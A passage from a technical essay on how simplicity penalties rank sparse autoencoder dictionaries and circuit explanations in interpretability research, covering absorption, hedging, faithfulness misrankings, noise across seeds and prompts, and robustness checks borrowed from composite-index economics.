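Sparsity can also favour a distorted dictionary when the SAE has enough active latents to reconstruct everything. This causes absorption, where a latent for "starts with S", for example, doesn't fire on particular S-words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) reproduced it with four artificial features and four latents. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. The SAE learned all four features when they were independent. But when feature 1 could fire only alongside feature 0, the SAE learned one latent that fired for feature 0 without feature 1, and another whose direction was the sum of the two features' directions.

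Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so only complexity separates them. For the two affected latents, the averages per input are:

| Measure | Separate latents | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| L1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Bits, each latent coded separately | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The absorbed dictionary Pareto-dominates the separate one by L0, so it ranks higher at every positive λ. Changing the penalty's shape does not reverse this ranking. When both features are present, the separate latents have strengths of (1, 1), and the absorbed ones have (1.41, 0) if every direction has length one. Starting from the smallest entry, the running totals are 1 and 2 for the separate latents, and 0 and 1.41 for the absorbed ones. By the earlier result for lists with different totals, the absorbed dictionary has a penalty at least as low under every increasing concave function.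 The ranking is stable across this very large class of penalties, but it puts the dictionary with the unreliable "starts with S" latent first.

Description length can reverse the ranking, though only narrowly. If the sender mentions feature 1 only when feature 0 is present, the separate latents need 0.99 bits. A code that used the fact that the absorbed latents never fire together would also need 0.99 bits. Adding a penalty to the admissible class is useful when that penalty does not share the other penalties' bias.

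Absorption also occurs in real SAEs. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that detected words starting with S fairly well but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but this effect disappeared after they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in sparser and wider SAEs.

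Making the dictionary narrower causes a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, it can reduce its error by mixing correlated features in one latent. In one of the paper's examples, an SAE has a single latent for two features, a parent that appears alone on 30% of inputs and a child that appears with the parent on another 10%. A latent that matches the parent has an average error of 0.100, and tilting it about 17 degrees towards the child reduces the error to 0.070. The tilted latent fires on exactly the same inputs, so its L0 is the same and it also Pareto-dominates the correct latent. Its L1 is slightly higher, 0.412 against 0.400, so an L1 penalty would rank the correct latent first only if λ were above about 2.6. At that strength, the loss is lower if neither latent activates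 at all.

Some distortions do respond to the penalty. When two features were positively correlated but could each appear alone, a stronger L1 penalty removed the hedging, because a mixed latent would fire on more inputs. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse another case that depends on λ. They use "absorption" for something different, the replacement of several child latents by a single latent for their shared parent. Suppose k children are active, and each consists of the parent direction plus a part of its own of length α. Separate latents have no error and an L0 of k. A single parent latent has an error of α²k and an L0 of 1. The parent latent therefore scores better above

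λ = α²k / (k − 1)

The earlier crossover formula puts the change in order at λ = 0.375 for three active children and α = 0.5. A researcher who swept λ would see when "fruit" replaces "apple", "banana" and "pear", but would not discover the missing S-words.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in them because their early latents form a very narrow SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports that a softer form of absorption remains, in which the parent latent stays on but fires more weakly when the child fires strongly. The paper suggests that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser SAE without one.

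### Does a real model have a true L0?

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, and there may not be a single correct value. The correct L0 depends on the dictionary's width as well as the network. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features active at once, though some hedging remained. They suspect that an L0 of 750 for Gemma-2-2B is too high for some latents and too low for others, because a BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all of them.

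The argument also assumes that features are linear. Researchers have found a few concepts that correspond to circles or other curved shapes, and it is unclear how many active latents such a concept should have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply in *SynthSAEBench* that SAEs fail even on artificial data where every feature is linear. Their best SAE detected true features with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.88, against 0.97 for classifiers trained with the right answers. This is good evidence that curved features don't cause all of SAEs' problems, but it does not show that real features are linear or that a true L0 exists.

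Even when a right L0 exists, using it may not be enough to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features represented in 100 dimensions and L0 set to the true value of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. The features overlap heavily in so few dimensions, so recovering them is much harder than recovering 50 features at right angles.

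When the features are unknown, a researcher needs an indirect sign that L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose decoder cosine similarity, the average of |cos(w_i, w_j)| over all pairs of latent directions. They reason that unrelated features point in nearly perpendicular directions, so latents that match them should have cosines near zero. If two such latents also each contain a 0.3 share of a third feature, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

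In the 50-feature data, this similarity measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They then trained SAEs at many L0 values on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing performance, averaged over more than 100 tasks, peaked near the same L0. They conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

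The agreement with probing matters because low similarity alone is weak evidence. The justification for using it assumes that the true features are at right angles, but related concepts, such as two dog breeds, may well have similar directions in a real network. A correct dictionary would then score worse than one that wrongly forced them apart. Probing does not depend on that assumption. In a later audit, Chanin also found this version of probing to be the most reliable SAE benchmark, although it was still poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

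That audit contains another stable but wrong ranking. With 500 latents zeroed, both the SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained. Ranking by either score would put a less-trained SAE above a more-trained one, and repeating the measurement would give the same wrong order.

There is also evidence against 200 as the correct L0 for Gemma-2-2B. For first-letter concepts, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest single latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. They warn against reading these as optimal values, because results varied by letter. The two studies also used different SAEs, and the probing tests could combine several latents. Still, the gap suggests that the best L0 depends on the concepts tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, since the curve was nearly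 flat over a wide range in one layer of Gemma.

If an L0 of 200 is even roughly right for Gemma-2-2B, most of SAEBench's recommended range of 20 to 200 is too low. BatchTopK's lead on reconstruction is clear only below an L0 of 100, where a lower error may come from more mixing. That lead is therefore little evidence that its latents are correct, though this doesn't make BatchTopK a worse design.

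### Circuits of the same size

Circuit comparisons can go wrong in a similar way, even when the circuits are the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits with equal numbers of components, found by the same method for the same task. A size penalty adds the same amount to both circuits' scores, so the one with less error ranks higher at every λ. They asked whether the lower-error circuit also behaves more like the network on new prompts.

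The main faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the network's, measured on 100 prompts. A second test used another 100 prompts to check how often the circuit gave the network's answer. For one task, which asks for a later year, any valid year counted. Both tests replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, a method called resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second test. The results below cover four tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. Edge-SP is a method that learns which edges to keep.

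| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one point is one prompt, so many of these reversals may be sampling noise. It is also debatable whether the second circuit is always better. KL divergence depends on all the probabilities, while answer agreement changes only when the top answer does, so a circuit can be closer to the network overall and still flip an answer that was nearly tied.

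Some reversals are too large to explain this way. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping components in and out of the handmade ones. Under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs from these edits involved a loss of at least 5 points. The problem was much worse with zero ablation, where 43% of pairs among the circuits that Edge-SP found were misranked, with an average loss of nearly 12 points.

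Agreement between faithfulness scores gave little protection against choosing the worse circuit. The three scores were KL divergence, the difference in logits between right and wrong answers, and the difference in their probabilities. Across the three ablation methods, the worse circuit did better on all three scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits, or about 8%. The scores share a weakness because they all come from the same runs, with the same replaced activations outside the circuit.

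Geng and colleagues argue that those replacements cause many of the errors. The components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, so replacing those inputs changes what the components compute. One circuit may perform better than another under this change without being closer to what the network normally does. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the network's own signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both the original and new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which weakens the evidence, but the result still supports their explanation. The restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute itself, so the test does not provide a better faithfulness score.

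Even a circuit that does well on new prompts may not use the network's mechanism, because testing on new prompts measures behaviour, and two different computations can give the same answers.

### Small circuits that miss the computation

Researchers have trained language models in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, hoping that the circuits inside will be small enough to understand. To find a circuit, they learn which nodes to remove while keeping the loss on a task low. A replication on small models found that these weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models at the same task loss. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several did not match what the full model was doing.

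One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one opening with a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still small for a task the model does not do.

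In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The pruning prompts always paired names of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, and many of those produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

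Individual parts also changed roles. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because its remaining nodes were almost inactive on everything except names. Another node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned circuit.

A circuit that uses such a shortcut can be smaller and have a lower loss on the pruning prompts than one that follows the model's computation. It then ranks higher at every λ, and only a different kind of test, such as the same-gender prompts, can reveal the shortcut. The choice of ablation raises the same concern. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, but the larger circuits may have been more faithful, even though they look worse on a plot of size against error.

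Part of the reduction in circuit size came from the model's final normalisation step, which rescales activations to a standard scale. Pruning shrinks the activations, so this step amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes can do what originally took many. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. This change improved performance on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

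## Choosing the penalties and running the test

Nobody can test a ranking under every possible penalty, so a researcher has to choose an admissible class. A robust ranking means more when the class is wide, but a wide class leaves more pairs undecided. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, describe this trade-off for indices that are weighted sums of several achievements, as the United Nations' Human Development Index was for health, education and income. Adding weightings to the class can remove robust comparisons but never create new ones.

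They also prove that if someone ranks some pairs of candidates and leaves others unranked, some class of weightings produces exactly those rankings, even if the researcher never stated one, provided four conditions hold. The rankings must be transitive, respect dominance, have no sudden breaks at the boundary, and stay the same when both candidates are blended in equal proportion with a third. An interpretability researcher could reject the blending condition, since circuits do not mix the way goods do, but the other three are hard to reject.

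### Three grounds for admitting a penalty

Formal criteria are mostly useful for excluding penalties. A researcher might require that a penalty never falls when a circuit gains an edge, or when an SAE gains dead latents. The second requirement rules out the Gini index. But counting edges and counting nodes both meet the first, and no formal criterion determines which is better.

Knowing what the explanation is for narrows the class of penalties much further. Suppose an auditor needs half an hour to understand each node and would spend between half an hour and two hours to reduce the error by 0.01. One node then counts as much as 0.0025 to 0.01 of error, so complexity is the number of nodes and λ lies in that range. But the ranking holds only for people in the auditor's position, and most published circuits have readers with different aims.

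General accounts of good explanation may be less tied to one reader. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations, and they list three ways to measure it: the number of entities, the description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. They note that different measures may rank explanations differently and call the right measure for interpretability an open question, so their account supports admitting several measures rather than choosing one.

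Another possible penalty comes from compact proofs, in which a researcher turns an explanation into a formal guarantee about the network's performance. The less computation it takes to check the guarantee, the simpler the explanation. This penalty is appealing because it does not depend on how anyone counts parts, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

Another of their three main virtues comes close to fixing λ. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

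log(accuracy of E) − k(E)

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k is a complexity measure. With the sign reversed, this is a penalised score with λ = 1. However, the first term adds up over all the data, while the second does not. Dividing by the number of prompts, n, gives an average error plus k/n, so λ is really 1/n. If one circuit takes 300 more bits to describe than another but predicts the network's answers better by half a bit per prompt, it scores better once there are more than 600 prompts. The right λ therefore depends on how much behaviour the explanation has to cover, and k is still open.

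Researchers should choose penalties mainly by purpose, since it is the only one of the three grounds that limits both the measure and its strength. They can then use formal criteria to exclude penalties with odd properties, and the explanatory virtues to find measures they overlooked.

Researchers should write down the class of penalties before they score any candidates. Otherwise they can too easily find a reason later to exclude a penalty that reverses a favourite result. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, suggest agreeing on a class by setting a minimum and maximum weight for each component. Two colleagues who disagree about the exact weights for edges and nodes may still agree that edges should get between 40% and 80% of the total. If someone later makes a good argument for another penalty, researchers can report the results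 with and without it.

### The procedure

With the class fixed, the test has five steps:

1. Fix the candidates and the error measure, including the ablation method and the prompts.
2. Compute every complexity measure in the class for every candidate, on the same subgraph that the error test preserves.
3. Check each pair for dominance across error and every complexity measure.
4. For each remaining pair, find the penalties at which the two candidates tie.
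5. Report the pairs with a robust order and list the undecided pairs, with the crossover for each.

The class will often include mixtures, such as 30% edges and 70% nodes, and there are infinitely many of these. Fortunately, only the pure measures need checking. If A's sizes on the m measures are a₁ to aₘ and B's are b₁ to bₘ, then under a mixture with weights w₁ to wₘ, A's size minus B's is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₘ(aₘ − bₘ)

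The weights are never negative, so if no bracket is positive, the sum cannot be positive. Conversely, if A is at least as small under every mixture, that includes each mixture that puts all the weight on one measure, so no bracket is positive. Foster and colleagues prove this for composite indices.

They also point out that the result doesn't depend on the scale of each component. For circuits, if A has no more error, edges or nodes than B, its log edge count and squared node count are no higher either. So if A dominates B, it does at least as well on any score that never improves when error or one of the sizes goes up, including many scores outside the chosen class.

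When λ has a limited range, checking each pure measure at both ends of the range is enough, because the difference between two scores is linear in the weights as well as in λ. With m measures, each pair needs 2m checks.

### Three circuits

The following example is invented, and its P and Q are unrelated to the earlier circuits with those names.

| Circuit | Edges | Nodes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
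| P | 10 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Q | 14 | 4 | 0.20 |
| R | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |

The class contains edges, nodes and all mixtures of the two, at any positive λ. R has more error, more edges and more nodes than either P or Q, so it is always last. P and Q have the same error, but P has fewer edges and Q has fewer nodes, so the order of these two depends on the mixture. If edges carry a share w of the weight and nodes carry the rest, the sizes are

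P: 10w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 4w

Q: 14w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 10w

These are equal at w = 1/3. Q ranks higher when edges carry less than a third of the weight, and P ranks higher when they carry more. Since the errors are equal, λ doesn't affect the order.

The result is a partial order in which R ranks below both P and Q, but P and Q are not ranked against each other. A researcher who had penalized only edges would have ranked P first, and one who had penalized only nodes would have ranked Q first. Researchers who agreed beforehand to give edges at least 40% of the weight can rank all three.

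Researchers often summarise how well two rankings agree with a single number, such as the Kendall coefficient used earlier to compare interpretability with steering. Here the two possible orders are P, Q, R and Q, P, R. They agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. That looks like weak agreement, and it doesn't show that R is certain to be last. The orders P, Q, R and P, R, Q have the same coefficient, but there P is certain to be first. A list of decided and undecided pairs is barely longer and much more useful, because it shows which places are certain.

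A fourth circuit, T, shows why it helps to limit λ. T has 20 edges, 9 nodes and an error of 0.10. It is the most accurate of the four circuits and the largest, so it is neither dominant nor dominated, and its rank is undecided when λ is unlimited. If λ is at most 0.006 per edge or node, T ranks above P throughout the class. T's error is 0.10 lower than P's, and even at the highest λ, its extra size adds only 10 × 0.006 = 0.06 to its penalty if the penalty counts edges and 3 × 0.006 = 0.018 if it counts nodes. The same check puts T above Q and R, so T is first, R is last, and only the order of P and Q remains undecided.

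### Variation between prompts

A ranking can also flip because of new prompts, a new random seed or a different ablation method, but the analysis so far treats the numbers in the table as exact. To separate these causes from the effect of the penalty, a researcher should keep the penalty fixed and rerun the test with different prompts, seeds and ablation methods. If the ranking flips in these reruns, the penalty did not cause the flip.

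Circuits vary a lot under this kind of repetition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, a method called the bootstrap, and ran circuit discovery on each. They did this for three tasks and three language models. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, about the same as for two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72.

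Circuits with different edges can have the same error, so variation in error matters more for rankings than variation in edges. On average, these circuits gave a different answer from the network on 44% of prompts, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across resamples. That is as large as the gap in error between P and R, so comparing discovery methods requires many resamples. When two particular circuits are compared, the circuits are already fixed, and only the evaluation prompts add noise.

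The discovery method's settings also matter. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings. Five produced circuits with the same error, 0.69, but with sizes ranging from 3 to 12 edges. If size is measured in edges, the 3-edge circuit ranks above the other four at every λ. But its output differs from the network's on 69% of prompts, so it barely explains the network's behavior. Before ranking candidates, a researcher should drop any whose error is too high for the purpose.

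The evidence on rephrasing is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80 for paraphrasing. But they did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement task, so the two averages cover different tasks. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied that task in GPT-2 Small. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They report that circuits also differed between templates on the other two tasks they tested.

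These findings are compatible if a circuit found from a mixture of templates is an average over several mechanisms, because that average can stay fairly stable as long as the mixture stays the same. The proportions of templates then act as another set of weights in the ranking, which nobody chose deliberately. A researcher can check whether these proportions affect the ranking by ranking the candidates separately on each template.

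Some of the variation comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. EAP-IG averages the gradient over the steps, while Wu and colleagues multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. In their experiments, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much with this method as with EAP-IG, and sometimes more.

### Changing the ablation method

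The ablation method can change a circuit's error more than sampling noise plausibly could. A well-known circuit for indirect object identification, found by hand, recovered 87% of the network's behaviour when its discoverers tested it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that other reasonable methods gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below 0%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher scores than averaging first and then dividing.

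Averaging before dividing is usually safer. Wu and colleagues show that a circuit's faithfulness on a single prompt can be very wrong when the full network's behaviour on that prompt is close to zero, because faithfulness divides by it. On one prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. A few prompts like that could decide a ranking based on the average of the ratios.

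If several ablation methods are defensible, a researcher can treat them like several complexity measures. Explanation A then ranks robustly above explanation B only if A has no more error under each method and is no larger under each measure. But the researcher should report reversals caused by changing the ablation separately from those caused by changing the complexity measure. If changing the ablation reverses a ranking, the researcher has to decide which task the circuit should perform, and can't decide that on grounds of simplicity.

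### Seeds and metrics for sparse autoencoders

SAEs also change when researchers repeat the training. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

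The choice of penalty affects this overlap. ReLU SAEs trained with L1 agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, and raising K made TopK SAEs agree less. So the number of seeds needed for a fair comparison may depend on the design. A ranking of designs can still be reliable when overlap is low, because two SAEs can learn different latents and still have nearly the same error and L0. Low overlap is a bigger problem for conclusions drawn from a particular latent.

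How well the evaluation metrics can detect differences between SAEs is a separate matter. Chanin ran the SAEBench metrics five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is significant at the 5% level. (The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and with only five runs the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78.)

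| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last metric, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. These thresholds cover only evaluation noise, so they suit comparisons between two particular SAEs. A claim about SAE designs also has to account for training noise.

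To measure that, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, using three seeds for each. The variants differed only in their number of nested levels. Of 34 metrics, only seven showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A metric that was pure noise would produce three different winners 3 times in 8, so this result is weaker evidence against the nine metrics than it may seem. Still, a single run on one of them is little evidence of which variant is best.

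The problem arises mostly when the differences between designs are small. When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two sparsity levels, the rankings from different metrics broadly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among the similar Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08. A large gap between designs in SAEBench may therefore be real even though the same metric cannot rank minor variants.

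Automated interpretability scores also depend on other choices in the scoring pipeline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four of them: the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. Together, the four choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE did, for all four scoring methods and both language models tested. For one scoring method on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE for less than 7%.

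They conclude that comparisons between papers may reflect the scoring pipeline rather than the SAEs. That is plausible, but the percentages overstate the problem for comparisons within a paper. Those percentages describe scores for individual latents, while a comparison of designs averages over hundreds of latents, which cancels out much of the random variation from the draw. The choice of text matters more because it can shift the average. On Pythia-160M, the average for the same scoring method ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four bodies of text, so two papers that used different texts could easily report a false difference of 0.1.

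A researcher can avoid most of this by scoring all the candidates with the same pipeline, but that does not help with choosing individual latents. For three of the four scoring methods, the top ten latents on one random draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict.

### Intervals for errors and crossovers

To compare two circuits, a researcher should test both on the same prompts and compute a confidence interval for the difference in error, rather than a separate interval for each error. Some prompts are hard for every circuit, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference.

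Suppose the errors of P and R are averages over the same 400 prompts, each circuit's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, and the correlation between the two circuits' errors is 0.8. The difference in error on a single prompt then has a variance of 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.036, and its average over 400 prompts has a standard error of about 0.0095. A 95% interval for R's extra error is 0.03 to 0.07. With different prompts for each circuit, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.09.

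The bootstrap gives the same kind of interval without assuming a formula for the variance, which is useful because faithfulness is a ratio. The researcher resamples the prompts perhaps 1,000 times, recalculates both errors each time, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. If the claim is meant to cover new wordings, the researcher should resample whole templates instead of single prompts. With only a handful of templates, the interval will be wide because they provide little evidence about new wordings.

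When the sizes are fixed, dividing the interval for the difference in error by the difference in size gives an interval for the crossover. T has 0.10 less error than P and 10 more edges, so their crossover is at 0.010 per edge. If the interval for the difference in error is 0.08 to 0.12, the interval for the crossover is 0.008 to 0.012. The highest λ in the class was 0.006, which is below this interval, so T ranks above P throughout the class even if the crossover is as low as 0.008.

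When a method finds new circuits in each resample, their sizes vary too. If the difference in size might be zero, the crossover, which is a ratio with that difference in the denominator, can take any value, and an average of crossovers is meaningless. The researcher can avoid dividing by computing, for each λ, an interval for the difference between the two scores. The report then lists the values of λ at which that interval contains zero, where the order is unresolved by the data.

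The same approach can show whether a reversal is real. Suppose the errors of P and Q differ by at most 0.01. At λ = 0.006, P leads by 4 × 0.006 = 0.024 if the penalty counts edges, and Q leads by 2 × 0.006 = 0.012 if it counts nodes. Both leads are larger than 0.01, so the reversal comes from the penalty. At λ = 0.002, the leads would be 0.008 and 0.004, and noise could explain either.

Whether testing many penalties requires a stricter significance level depends on the claim. To claim that A beats B throughout the class, a researcher needs a significant lead at every pure measure and at both ends of the range for λ. Requiring all the tests to succeed makes a false claim less likely, so the usual 5% level is enough for each. Searching many penalties for one that reverses a ranking requires a correction for multiple tests, because each extra penalty is another chance to find a reversal by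 luck. A study that compares many pairs of candidates also needs a correction.

### Known answers and random circuits

A careful test can go wrong without any sign of it in the results. One check is to run it where the right answer is known. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes tests on tiny transformers that researchers compiled from short programs instead of training, so the algorithm is known exactly. Three discovery methods had failed to recover the known circuits fully, but they recovered them perfectly once researchers used the same ablation method to define the correct circuit and to guide the search.

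The reason was an edge that carried only token positions. These are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation destroys them, so the edge has to stay in the circuit. If both versions of the circuit are candidates, a penalty test should rank the smaller one higher at every positive λ under resampling. Under zero ablation the smaller one has more error, so the order should depend on λ.

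For SAEs, Chanin used artificial activations with known features and built a perfect SAE for them. On the score for removing spurious correlations, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs when 10 latents were removed, the score's usual setting. Changing the simplicity penalty cannot fix such an evaluation. The control should cover several sparsity levels, because a correct dictionary can also reconstruct activations worse than an incorrect one when L0 is below its true value.

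A second control is to include candidates that should rank low. Chanin added SAEs with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. A ranking could fail this test because, according to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs with random features can match trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

The equivalent for circuits is to draw a few hundred random circuits with the same number of edges and nodes as each candidate. If a candidate's error is no lower than that of most of its random counterparts, its rank matters little. The researcher can also use random circuits to test the procedure itself, by splitting them at random into two groups, treating the groups as the output of two rival methods, and running the whole comparison. This is repeated with many random splits. Since the two groups don't really differ,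 the test is too lenient if the comparison produces a robust winner in much more than 5% of the splits.

### Similar tests in other fields

Economists who rank countries have the closest equivalent to this test. In an earlier version of their paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) applied their test to the Human Development Index for 177 countries. Of the 15,576 pairs of countries, 69.8% kept their order under every possible weighting of the index's three components. Among the top ten countries, only 4 of 45 pairs did. Australia's score was about 0.006 higher than Sweden's, and Ireland's was about 0.006 higher than Canada's. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no weighting could reverse its lead, but a modest shift of weight towards health put Canada ahead of Ireland. The components therefore need to be checked even when the lead in the score is large.

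Robust pairs are probably less common among explanations than among countries. Richer countries tend to be healthier and better educated, so the components of the index mostly agree. Adding edges to an explanation tends to reduce its error, so error and size usually favor different explanations. Foster, McGillivray and Seth link the share of robust comparisons to Kendall's coefficient, τ, in *Composite Indices*. With two components and no ties, a pair is robust exactly when both components rank it the same way, so the share of robust pairs is (1 + τ)/2. In the example of P, Q and R, τ between the ranking by edges and the ranking by nodes is 1/3, so two thirds of the pairs are robust. The coefficient doesn't show which pairs are robust.

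The economists' most useful addition is a measure of how robust each ranking is. Foster and colleagues start from a preferred weighting and let a share ε of the weight move anywhere. The robustness of a ranking is the largest ε that cannot reverse it. Suppose a researcher prefers to give edges two thirds of the weight. P then has a size of 8.67 and Q has 10.67, so P leads by 2. The worst case for P is a penalty that counts only nodes, where Q leads by 2. P stays ahead as long as

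2(1 − ε) − 2ε ≥ 0

which holds up to ε = 1/2. P's lead over R has an ε of 1, since no weighting reverses it. Readers who distrust the chosen class can use these values to judge the rankings for themselves.

A specification curve, which is popular in psychology and economics, covers a wider range of choices. The researcher lists every defensible way to run an analysis, runs them all, and plots the results in order. For circuits, three ablation methods, two error metrics and ten penalties would give 60 comparisons of the same pair. The plot can show that a ranking depends on the ablation method and hardly at all on the penalty, which a dominance check on penalties alone would miss. But the share of analyses that favour a candidate depends on which analyses are listed, so it is not a probability. For example, P beats Q in three cases out of five if the edge weights tested are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75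 and 1, but in only one if they are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.

Stability selection is a statistical method for dealing with sampling noise. It runs a selection method on many random halves of the data, over a range of penalty strengths, and keeps the variables selected in a large share of the halves at some strength. A circuit researcher could do the same with prompts and edges. The resulting candidates would depend less on the choice of prompts, but the method does not rank them. Stable edges also may not make a good circuit, since the core of shared edges that Makou and colleagues tested often gave wrong answers on its own.
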